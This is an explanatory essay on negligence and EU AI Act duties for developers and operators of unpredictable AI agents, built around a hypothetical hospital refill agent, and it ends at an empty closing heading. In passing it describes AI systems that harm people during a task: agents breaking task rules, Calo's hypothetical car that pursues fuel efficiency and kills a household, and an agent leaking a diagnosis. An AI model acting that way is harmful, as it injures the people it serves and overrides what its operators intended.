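# Duties of care of developers and operators when an AI system's outputs cannot be fully predicted

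## What is asked of developers and operators, and why learned systems make it hard

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, for example, and companies that build AI systems and organisations that use them can owe one too. In the United States, the duty comes mainly from negligence law, which courts have developed case by case and which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. In the European Union, legislation supplies more of the detail, above all the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The difficulty in both places is that a developer can know that its system will sometimes go wrong without knowing which output will be wrong.

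To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a company builds a refill agent, which decides whether patients may have more of a medicine they already take. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions. This one can read patient records and send orders to the dispensing system. A hospital runs the agent, which makes 1,000,000 refill decisions a month for patients the company's engineers never meet. The hospital's staff did not train it.

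### Written rules and learned behaviour

Older refill software follows rules that a programmer wrote. For example, it might refuse any request that arrives fewer than 25 days after the last fill. Anyone who can read the code can work out in advance what the program will do with a request. Such software has bugs, some of them dangerous, but each bug is somewhere in the code, and the same circumstances will usually trigger it again.

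A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, the system works through very large numbers of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its processing units when the system makes mistakes. Nobody writes down the rules that result, and no line of code deals with blood thinners. *AI and World Models* (2026) states that, in practice, the only way to predict what such a network will do with a given set of inputs is to run it on them. Even afterwards, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page.

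Chance also makes outputs harder to predict. Most current agents have a language model at their core, and Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* how it produces text. The model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, and a decoder may then draw the next token with a pseudo-random number generator. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token passages. An engineer can reproduce a run exactly by holding fixed the model, the input, the decoding procedure, the generator's state and the numerical environment, but a hospital that rents access to a model over the internet controls few of these.

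Engineers can set the "temperature", which controls how randomly tokens are drawn, to zero, so that the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token. Some variation remains, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces it to arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum. A server may add in a different order when it processes several requests together than when it processes one alone, and if two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one scores higher. The refill agent could therefore treat the same request differently depending on which other requests reached the server at the same time.

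In an agent, small differences can grow. Hydari and Iqbal write the agent's working cycle as

S → Y → A → O → S′

where S is everything the agent has available at that moment, Y is the text the model produces, A is the action that software reads out of that text, O is what comes back from the outside world, and S′ is the updated state from which the next round starts. One different token can mean a different database query, and each later step then builds on what that query returned. Errors also accumulate. If every step fails independently with probability p, a chain of n steps finishes without error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so 20 steps at 99% each give about 82%.

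Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this kind of drift. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same call, so any difference had to come from the model. The models mostly chose the same tools in the same order (an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical) but filled in the details less consistently (0.69). When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old now, and their overall success rate of 77.1% is weak evidence about current ones. Yagubyan judged the variation in details harmless because it did not predict failure. That may be right for calendar entries and search phrases, but the details of a refill order include the drug and the dose.

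Variation can be a problem even when the answers are correct. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) calls it "a hard blocker" in regulated fields such as clinical decision support, because people there need an agent to follow a procedure they can predict and audit.

Learned systems also receive inputs unlike those in their training data, such as a new drug, a record format inherited from another clinic, or an oddly worded message. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a mild version of this problem by rewording instructions without changing their meaning. Most of the 15 models they tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, handled failing tools and changed data formats well. Many still had trouble with the reworded instructions, although the newest showed modest improvement.

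### What a developer can know in advance

Researchers can still measure how often a system fails without predicting any single output. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, calculated the share of successes, p̂, and scored consistency as (2p̂ − 1)². The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails at the task, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Consistency was low across all the models. Overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, though the most recent models broke the rules of their tasks markedly less often.

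The same method works for the refill agent. Suppose its developer draws 100,000 past requests at random, has pharmacists check the agent's decisions, and finds 10 dangerous errors. The best estimate is one error in 10,000 decisions, or 100 a month at the hospital's volume, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48 to 184. If errors occur independently at the estimated rate, the chance of a month without any is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero, but nobody can predict which patients will be affected.

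The estimate covers only requests that resemble the sample, and errors can cluster. If a laboratory changes its units, for example, the agent may misread every result that follows. *AI and World Models* goes further, arguing that passing a test case shows only that a network can handle that case. This is fair as a point about theory, since no known law lets us infer the result for one input from the result for another, but random sampling does not need such a law, just as opinion polling does not need a complete theory of voters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the narrower point that developers cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will not behave harmfully. A measured error rate on a defined task falls well short of such an assurance, but a developer can still use it to establish that precautions are needed and roughly how many failures those precautions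 will have to catch.

### Developers and operators

A developer, which EU law calls the "provider", builds, trains or markets a system. An operator, which EU law calls the "deployer", is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The AI Act itself uses "operator" differently, as an umbrella term covering both.

The roles of developer and operator divide neatly between the company and the hospital in the case of the refill agent. Other supply chains are longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a firm that designs a customer-service chatbot on top of another firm's general-purpose system. One company can also hold both roles, as when an AI laboratory uses its own model internally to write code or run experiments. The laboratory then controls both training and day-to-day use, and there is no customer who could be responsible for misuse.

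The AI Act partly addresses this overlap. Under Article 75, as amended in 2026, the EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office has exclusive competence over a deployer of such a system only when the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. Unlike negligence law, the Act also has a general exemption for research, which may cover a laboratory's internal system. Article 2(6), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

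### Negligence and the other sources of obligation

A person who sues in negligence must prove five things, each to the standard of "more likely than not".

| Element | What the claimant must show | For the refill agent |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant owed the claimant reasonable care | The hospital owes it to its patients. The developer probably does too: since *MacPherson v. Buick* (New York, 1916), American courts have come to hold makers of goods responsible to people who never bought from them |
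| Breach | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have taken | The developer skipped a test that a careful company would have run, or the hospital ignored repeated complaints |
| Factual cause | The harm would not have happened without the breach | The missing test would have exposed this kind of error, and the developer would have fixed it |
| Proximate cause | The harm belongs to the risks that made the conduct careless | An overdose does. A car crash on the way to the hospital to complain ordinarily does not |
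| Damage | The claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises | Poisoning counts. A wrong order that a pharmacist catches in time normally does not |

Under negligence law, a defendant who took reasonable care is not liable, however severe the injury. What counts as reasonable care depends partly on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that kind. Lawyers dispute how specific that anticipation must be.

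In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) expects the common law of torts, the judge-made law of civil wrongs that includes negligence, to govern most frontier AI development until legislatures do more. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability, although the literature has largely preferred other rules. He argues that AI models do too many different things for a narrower regime, and that negligence gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to other people.

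The alternatives matter because an injured person may have more than one claim. Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it took reasonable care, and American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, and scholars have debated whether it should extend to AI agents. Product liability applies to those who make or sell a defective product, often without proof of carelessness, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product. For the refill agent, a product claim fits the developer better than the hospital, which sells no software. It fits even less well for a laboratory that runs its own model, and Ramakrishnan lists such internal deployment among the limits on its scope.

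Statutes set duties in advance, and a regulator can often enforce them before anyone gets hurt. Contracts bind the parties who make them. When the hospital buys the refill agent, it can insist on a maximum error rate, access to records and compensation for its losses. The patient is not a party to that contract and normally cannot sue to enforce it.

Contract matters most where the only loss is financial, because courts often refuse negligence claims for loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's person or property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the Supreme Court of California rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income when a gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood. Courts worry that one careless act can cause financial loss across an economy with no clear limit, and they reason that commercial parties can divide such risks by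 agreement. There are exceptions, such as claims against some professionals by clients who rely on their advice.

So if the refill agent orders a double dose and the patient falls ill, negligence covers the medical bills and lost wages, because they follow from a bodily injury. If the agent sends out thousands of needless refills that nobody takes, the insurer that paid for them has lost only money and will usually have to rely on its contracts to recover it. This gap is sizeable for AI agents. In the simulated customer-service work that Rabanser and colleagues studied, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts narrow the gap by extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injury where a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

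### When the EU's duties begin to apply

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Cooley, these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended Article 113 to move the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Its preamble says the dates were moved because technical standards and the national bodies that were to assess compliance were late. If the refill agent qualifies as a medical device that needs third-party assessment, the 2028 date applies to it.

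If a system was on the market before the Act's high-risk rules took effect for it, the rules apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. When a developer keeps retraining a learned system, people will disagree about which changes are significant. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The postponement does not affect negligence, product liability or contract law, which apply to the refill agent from its first day of use.

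### The defence of unpredictability

When a wrong prescription refill injures a patient, the developer may truthfully say that nobody could have predicted that output. The patient's lawyer may answer that the developer's own tests indicated about a hundred such errors a month. Is the unpredictability of that one output a defense against a claim of carelessness?

EU legislators have adopted a test for one narrow class of outputs, and it does not depend on predicting the individual case. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5(1a) of the AI Act has barred providers from marketing systems for which non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The test concerns a kind of output, so a provider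 gains little by showing that it could not have foreseen a particular image. No comparable provision covers a wrong refill, so a judge in a negligence case has to work from older decisions about what a careful person should have foreseen.

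## When harm counts as foreseeable although the exact output was not

American courts consider foreseeability when deciding three questions in a negligence case: whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the injury was closely enough connected to the breach. A developer can lose the foreseeability argument on one question and win it on another. Courts seldom require the exact event to have been predictable, but they disagree about how general a prediction is enough.

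### Duty, breach and proximate cause

Duty is a question of law, so a judge decides it, sometimes before the claimant has seen any of the developer's internal documents. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends. In a case about the refill agent, the judge might ask whether a company that builds such a system should expect its mistakes to injure patients.

Juries usually decide breach and proximate cause. According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), American jurors judge breach from the position of a reasonable person at the time, without hindsight, and consider how likely an injury was, how severe it might be and what precautions were available. Most courts do not ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the particular injury. If two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers in a parked car, they were equally negligent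 because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

The analysis of proximate cause starts from the injury that actually happened. In *Tetro v. Town of Stratford* (1983), Connecticut's highest court asked whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk" that the defendant's negligence had created. A claim can fail on this question even if the defendant owed a duty and breached it. Jurors in a refill case might agree that the developer tested too little, but they would still have to decide whether this patient's poisoning was the kind of harm that made more testing necessary.

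### Palsgraf and the unexpected victim

New York's highest court split four to three over the role of foreseeability in *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co.* (1928). A man carrying a small parcel jumped aboard a moving train and seemed about to fall. One guard reached out to help him, another pushed him from behind, and the parcel dropped onto the rails. It looked like an ordinary bundle wrapped in newspaper but contained fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales many feet away on the platform, and they struck Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a different train.

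Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, dismissed Palsgraf's claim. The guards might have been careless towards the owner of the parcel, but nothing about it suggested danger to somebody so far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Since the railroad had breached no duty to Palsgraf, he did not need to consider proximate cause.

Judge William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty to the world at large. In his view, a person whose act unreasonably threatens anybody is liable to everyone it in fact injures, up to the limit that proximate cause sets. He wrote that the law stops tracing consequences at a certain point for reasons of convenience, public policy and rough justice, and added, "This is not logic. It is practical politics." He would have let Palsgraf keep her verdict because, given an explosion, an injury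 to someone standing where she stood was likely, even if nobody could have predicted whether glass, flying fragments or wreckage would cause it.

In *New Private Law Theory and Tort Law*, Hylton reads Cardozo's opinion as an attempt to make results more predictable by moving decisions from juries to judges. That is one reason developers would rather argue foreseeability at the duty stage.

But the opinion helps the developer of a refill agent less than its reputation suggests. Palsgraf was an unexpected victim, whereas a refill agent's decisions predictably affect patients. The developer objects that the error came about in an unexpected way, but Cardozo and Andrews largely agreed that this does not necessarily prevent liability. Cardozo quoted an earlier decision that a defendant need not have had notice of the "particular method" of an accident if the possibility of an accident was clear.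 He added that someone who sets loose a force known to be destructive does not always escape liability when it takes an unexpected path.

### The type of harm and the way it happens

English law draws this distinction more explicitly. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, caught fire and did great damage. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, held that the defendants did not have to pay for the fire. They could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different type of damage. The Privy Council also rejected the 1921 *Polemis* rule, on which Andrews had relied, that a careless defendant must pay for every direct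 consequence.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended in an Edinburgh street, covered by a tent and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went to explore. A lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy suffered severe burns. The defence argued that nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords found for the boy, because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable and the explosion was only an unusual way of causing them. Lawyers usually combine the two decisions into the rule that the type of harm must be foreseeable, but not the manner in which it comes about.

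The type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the manner in which it happens. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and a chemical reaction that nobody knew about then threw the liquid over a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim. It accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of event, although either would have burned him with the same liquid. In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a council had left a rotten boat on a housing estate, and two teenagers jacked it up to repair it. The boat fell on one of them and left him paralysed. The Court of Appeal thought the foreseeable risk was that children would climb on the boat and fall through the planks. The House of Lords described the risk as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt, and it ruled in the boy's favour.

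Evidence about what the defendant should have known can matter just as much. The owners of two ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own case with different evidence, and the defendants, who had won the earlier case over the same fire, lost. The Privy Council concluded that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire, and that ignoring it was unreasonable when stopping the leak cost nothing. A developer's error counts could likewise show that the developer should have recognised a risk.

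### How the description decides the case

According to *Foreseeability Conventions* (Witt and Savige, 2023), critics have complained for more than a century that a decision-maker can call almost any consequence foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how the events are described. California's highest court joked in 1989 that there are "clear judicial days on which a court can foresee forever".

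*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928) shows how much foreseeability depends on how a court describes the danger. When the New York Court of Appeals refused to rehear the case, it described the danger as injury from a falling package not known to contain explosives. On that description, even someone standing closer to the blast was not at foreseeable risk. The answer would have been less obvious if the judges had asked whether pushing a man onto a moving train might hurt somebody on the platform.

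Suppose the refill agent handles a prescription for a patient who takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. The drug is taken once a week for this disease and can kill if taken daily. Her record, which came from another clinic, gives the dose followed by "M", meaning Monday. The agent reads "M" as "morning" and orders a daily dose. It had read the same record correctly a month earlier, but this time the server was busy, which changed how the arithmetic rounded and led the agent to choose the other of two tokens with nearly equal scores. The patient takes the tablets as labelled and is poisoned.

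| Description of the harm | Could a careful developer have anticipated it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders a wrong dose | Yes. The developer's own tests found dangerous errors | Foreseeable |
| The agent turns a weekly dose of methotrexate into a daily one | Very probably. Doctors, pharmacists and patients have made the same mistake for decades | Foreseeable |
| The agent misreads "M" in an imported record because a busy server rounded a sum differently | No | Unforeseeable |

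All three descriptions are true, but the narrowest would excuse almost any developer, because any accident looks like a freak event when described in enough detail. The developer's tests suggested one dangerous error in 10,000 decisions. Suppose a million equally likely chains of inputs can lead to such an error. Each chain then has a probability of one in 10 billion per decision. At a million decisions a month, the hospital would expect any particular chain about once in 830 years. But it would expect about 100 dangerous errors every month, because the probability of one is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains.

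In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane raises the same difficulty with a self-driving car that runs over a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The car may not have learned that people do this, or its training data may have lacked only red-headed people who do it. Rane asks whether the company should be able to plead ignorance in either case.

The reason the conduct was careless is a better guide than whether "some harm" was foreseeable, which is too broad a test. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (Kowert, 2017) quotes a rule from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, for cases where an outside force also contributed to the harm. The rule limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In a standard classroom example, an adult gives a child a loaded gun, which is careless because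 the child may shoot someone. If the child drops the gun on her foot and breaks a toe, that injury comes from a different risk.

For the methotrexate patient, the right description of the harm therefore depends on what the developer did wrong. If it never checked whether the agent confused daily with weekly doses, that omission created a risk that patients would take drugs too often, and this patient did. Knowing why the agent misread the "M" may help an engineer repair it, but the reason does not change the danger.

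### How American states differ

A claimant's chances also depend on where the case is heard. *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (Cardi, 2011) reviewed case law from every US jurisdiction. According to Abungu's summary, foreseeability was part of the test for duty in nearly all of them, and courts often called it the most important factor. But courts disagreed about what had to be foreseeable. Roughly equal numbers looked to the harm in question, harm to the particular plaintiff, the risk, or foreseeability in general.

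Courts also differed in how closely they looked at the facts. Most examined the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others said they were asking whether the injury belonged to a class of risks the defendant had created, but often decided on the details of the case anyway. Only a handful consistently asked a general question at the duty stage and left the specific injury to proximate cause. Courts in at least 36 jurisdictions openly treated public policy as central too, so a judge could accept that a harm was foreseeable and still find no duty.

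Some states have removed foreseeability from the duty question, as the Restatement (Third) recommends. Arizona and Wisconsin had done so before Cardi wrote, and Abungu reports that Kentucky and New Mexico have since followed. The reasoning is that foreseeability depends heavily on facts, which juries are supposed to decide. According to Abungu, Kentucky's courts made the change largely because judges had been ending too many cases before trial.

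Abungu sorts the states into three groups. Oregon's courts in effect presume a duty. Iowa and Nebraska presume one unless there are strong reasons of policy or principle against it. New York decides from the circumstances of each case, which gives a developer the most scope to argue for a narrow description. Even there, the methotrexate patient would probably establish a duty, because the agent was ordering medicine for her and *MacPherson*, which opened the way for claims like hers, was a New York decision. A less direct claimant, such as a grandchild who swallows tablets left over from an oversized refill, would have a harder time.

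### The view that learned systems defeat the test

Some scholars see a more basic problem than the choice of description. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for machines because they can control and predict what the machines do. If a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, he argued, its maker can no longer do either, so it would be unfair to blame the maker for what the machine does. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) credits Matthias with coining the term "responsibility gap" for this problem.

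The lawyer Curtis Karnow applied similar reasoning to torts. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) summarises his view that complicated robots interact with complicated surroundings in ways nobody can work out in advance, so neither their actions nor the resulting harms are foreseeable in the sense the law requires. Karnow thought this was a problem for strict liability as well as negligence, since both use foreseeability to set limits. In 2018, Yavar Bathaee made a related point about "black box" models, which can find patterns no human can visualise and reach solutions no human would have tried. He asked how the law's "reasonable person" could foresee what a model will do if the people who built it cannot.

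Ryan Calo, a law professor, worries about harms of an unexpected type. In a 2018 column he imagined a hybrid car that is allowed to experiment with ways to save fuel. The car learns that it runs more efficiently when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine all night in the garage, and the exhaust fumes kill the household. A designer worried about collisions might never have thought of this type of harm.

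Kowert reports the suggestion that a learning system's behaviour might count as a "superseding cause", a later event so unexpected that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, but doubts that this defence will protect developers completely. American courts have been absorbing it into the ordinary analysis of proximate cause and the division of fault between parties. It also fails when the defendant had a duty to guard against the very event that happened. Kowert quotes Judge Richard Posner's example of a zoo that lets a tiger escape and cannot avoid liability by calling the tiger the superseding cause of the mauling. By the same logic, a company that should have guarded against erratic orders cannot avoid liability by calling such an order a superseding cause.

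These arguments prove less than they seem to. Matthias is right that nobody at the company chose to give the patient a daily dose, but a negligence claim concerns what people did earlier, when they tested the agent, decided it was good enough and released it despite known dangers. Similarly, the answer to Bathaee's question is that a reasonable developer has to foresee only that some outputs of a dangerous kind will occur, not the exact output. Calo's example is harder, because the developer may not have had that kind of danger in mind.

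As Abungu reports, Maarten Herbosch argues that a developer or user can be negligent if a reasonable person in its position would have foreseen the category of harm. He thinks AI calls for refinements to negligence law rather than a new system. Gabriel Weil accepts that foreseeability is very uncertain for some failures, including complicated failures of alignment (making a system pursue what people intend) and misuse by malicious people. He still urges judges deciding proximate cause to take a broad view and hold developers liable if the general risk was reasonably foreseeable, though he also argues for strict liability in some cases. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Abungu also cites, think it unclear how judges will treat unforeseeability in AI cases.

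### Abungu's argument from design choices

Abungu thinks these replies explain how the law could cope with unpredictable systems, but not why it should count more harms as foreseeable rather than fewer. He argues that it should count more because developers choose the unpredictability.

He starts from "abstraction", the engineering practice of describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. In an example he borrows from Andrew Selbst and colleagues, an engineer designing a coffee machine thinks about water and beans going in and coffee coming out, and leaves the supply of water and beans to others. By drawing that boundary, the engineer also decides who is responsible for what.

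Developers of learned systems make "abstraction choices" too. They could use simple decision trees or written rules, whose workings people can follow, but they usually prefer large neural networks because those are more accurate and can do more. They also choose to give systems autonomy. In reinforcement learning, for example, they specify a reward and let the system find its own ways of earning it, which means giving up the ability to say what it will do in every situation. Abungu concludes that developers should not be able to use unpredictability as a defence when they accepted it in exchange for performance.

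Abungu considers three objections to this account. The first is that such systems are inherently opaque, because new behaviour emerges and designers cannot know everything. He partly agrees but says that broader design choices could reduce the problem considerably. The second is that companies spend heavily on interpretability, the study of what happens inside their models. He answers that they do so after the fact and still put performance first. The third is that the whole industry builds systems this way, but courts have often held that a common practice can fall short of reasonable care.

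How convincing this argument is depends on the system. The developer of a refill agent had an alternative, because hospitals were already using software with written rules. For an assistant that has to converse about anything, no decision tree would do, and the only real alternative is not to build it. The developer can still choose that, but "you should have built something simpler" becomes a weak criticism. The patient in the methotrexate case does not need the argument, because the developer's own tests showed that dangerous errors would occur, which makes them foreseeable whatever the reason for the system's opacity. Abungu's argument matters more where no test revealed the danger and the developer says that nobody could have known.

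His proposed reform concerns only the duty stage. Courts would treat as foreseeable any personal injury, to anyone, that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent. The rule would apply to claims against developers of agents that work with little or no human supervision, and would exclude purely financial loss. Oregon would not need to change anything. States such as Iowa and Nebraska would deny a duty on policy grounds only in extraordinary cases, such as when national security is at stake. States that decide duty on the facts of each case would adopt the new category.

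Abungu tests the proposal on a hospital agent that schedules operations and wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state that looks closely at the facts, the developer might argue that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A judge who agreed could end the case before a jury heard it. Under Abungu's rule, the family would only have to show a personal injury from one of the listed causes. A jury would then consider whether the developer had been careless and whether the death was closely enough connected to the risk.

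Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that it is unfair to make people answer for harms they could not foresee, and also pointless, since nobody can take precautions against the unforeseeable. Their objection applies to any attempt to take foreseeability out of duty. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at breach and proximate cause. He adds that a broader duty would give injured people better access to the courts and might encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models. The first reply is stronger, because access to a court does little for a claimant who then cannot prove breach.

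Abungu also expects complaints that his rule would unsettle the law and discourage useful inventions. He answers that the rule covers a narrow group of cases, that courts also changed negligence law during the industrial revolution, and that careful developers could still defend themselves before a jury. That group may grow, since AI agents are spreading through hospitals, homes and transport. But for a careful developer, a finding of duty mainly means the expense of a longer lawsuit, a smaller burden than automatic liability.

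### Rane's questions for courts

Rane is more concerned with who has the information. Ordinary people cannot foresee what an AI system will do, partly because its fluent language leads them to expect human judgement behind it. Developers could learn much more by testing, but they have little reason to test thoroughly or publish what they find. This is the "paradox" of Rane's title. If liability depended only on what a developer actually knew, the developer that knew least would be best protected. Negligence law partly avoids this because liability also depends on what the defendant should have known.

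Rane suggests that a court deciding whether an AI system's behaviour was foreseeable should ask:

- Did anyone test the system for known problems, such as bias and confused concepts?
- Did the tests use a representative sample of real uses, with an outsider checking that it was representative?
- Did the developer leave out or hide embarrassing results?
- Who supplied the test data, and can third parties examine it?

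Two further questions are whether unpredictable behaviour could cause serious harm in the setting where the system is used, and whether a human can override its decisions. Both questions would need good answers for the refill agent. Rane proposes that courts presume AI should not make decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm to people. Developers could rebut this presumption with published analyses of the system's behaviour, independent tests and data that others can check. Rane also proposes that courts presume AI behaves less predictably than people do, and calls it "foreseeably unforeseeable".

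The questions would help a judge more than another general definition of foreseeability. In the methotrexate case, the question about representative samples leads directly to whether the developer tested records imported from other clinics. But most of the questions are about breach rather than foreseeability. They concern how well the developer investigated a danger, and a developer that investigated thoroughly may have clearly foreseen the harm.

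Rane also argues that a company which publishes its car's weaknesses should bear less responsibility for later accidents, because publication makes those accidents more foreseeable to others. This argument holds only if the people at risk can use the information. A city can keep the car off crowded streets, but a pedestrian who never read the report gains nothing from it, and neither does a patient who does not know that software approved her prescription. The company also has more reason to fix weaknesses it knows about. Rane is also wrong that the makers of the main closed systems publish no analyses of how their models misbehave. Several release long reports with new models, although they decide what to include.

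### What limits liability under a broad test

Misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover nearly every way an agent could hurt someone, so under Abungu's rule almost any personal injury would be foreseeable at the duty stage. Foreseeability would therefore hardly restrict the developer's duty. But the claimant must still prove breach and factual cause, so a developer that took reasonable care is not liable, even if everyone could foresee that some patients would suffer.

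Liability also requires that the harm result from the risk that made the developer's conduct careless. Suppose the refill agent orders the right drug but emails the patient's diagnosis to her employer, and she becomes severely depressed. If the developer's only fault was skipping a test for dosing errors, her depression did not result from the risk that made the omission careless. It did if the developer was careless in giving the agent access to email for no good reason. The outcome therefore depends on which precaution the claimant says was missing.

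The same analysis applies to Calo's car. Perhaps nobody expected the car to run its engine at night to charge its battery, but people have long known that running an engine in a closed garage can kill. If the developer let the software start the engine by itself and did nothing to prevent this indoors, the deaths fall within an obvious risk. They would not fall within the risk created by inadequate brake testing, if that were the developer's only mistake. Some harms may remain that no careful person would have thought of under any sensible description, and negligence law gives their victims no compensation. Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose guarantee funds, financed at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate these victims.

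The developer can still rely on its narrow description when arguing proximate cause. Abungu sees no need for reform there and accepts that a claim may fail because the harm resulted from an unexpected chain of events. Yet the older cases he cites suggest that courts will accept some very odd chains, since they held the injuries in both of the following cases foreseeable. In one, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it hit the same train again and injured a passenger. In the other, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander when workers removed the taxi. A misread "M" is no stranger than either, but a jury that hears mainly about rounding errors and busy servers might disagree. Abungu's rule on duty would not help the patient at this stage, but Weil's broad reading of proximate cause would.

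### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida issued one of the first American rulings on a chatbot maker's duty of care. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to chatbots that play invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in 2024. He had spent months talking to the chatbots. Garcia also sued Google, which had ties to the company.

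On 21 May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the negligence claim. Florida is a favourable state for such a claim because, since *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), its courts have asked at the duty stage whether the defendant's conduct created a general "zone of risk", and have left the specific injury to proximate cause. At that point, Garcia therefore only had to allege that releasing the chatbots to the public had created a foreseeable risk of harm, not that the company could have predicted any particular message to her son. Abungu's account suggests that in a state that decides duty on the particular facts, the company might have ended the case before trial by arguing that nobody could have anticipated those messages.

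The court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, and did not decide breach or proximate cause. Proximate cause might have been difficult to prove, because courts have often treated suicide as a superseding cause. But Posner's reasoning about the tiger also applies to a hospital that fails to watch patients it knows are suicidal, and Garcia could have argued that the company had similar warning. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury decided the issue.

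## How much testing and limiting the duty requires

Every precaution imposes some burden, and negligence law does not require a developer to take all of them. American courts and scholars often describe the limit with a formula from a case about a sunken barge.

In January 1944, six barges broke loose while workers were moving barges between crowded piers in New York Harbor. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in one, the *Anna C*, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless to leave it unattended, which would reduce the owner's compensation.

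Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is liable for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

He applied the formula without numbers. He reasoned that on a short January day in wartime, with barges constantly on the move, somebody might well handle the lines carelessly, so the owner should have kept a man aboard during working hours. He did not decide whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

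Hand thus considered the working day separately from the night, and lawyers who use the formula now assess other precautions separately too. B is the burden of one more precaution, and P × L is the expected harm it would prevent with the earlier ones already in place. Jurors rarely see the formula, since under standard instructions they decide only what a reasonably careful person would have done. The formula is more useful to lawyers and judges who must explain why a missing precaution was or was not worth taking.

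### What a clean test can show

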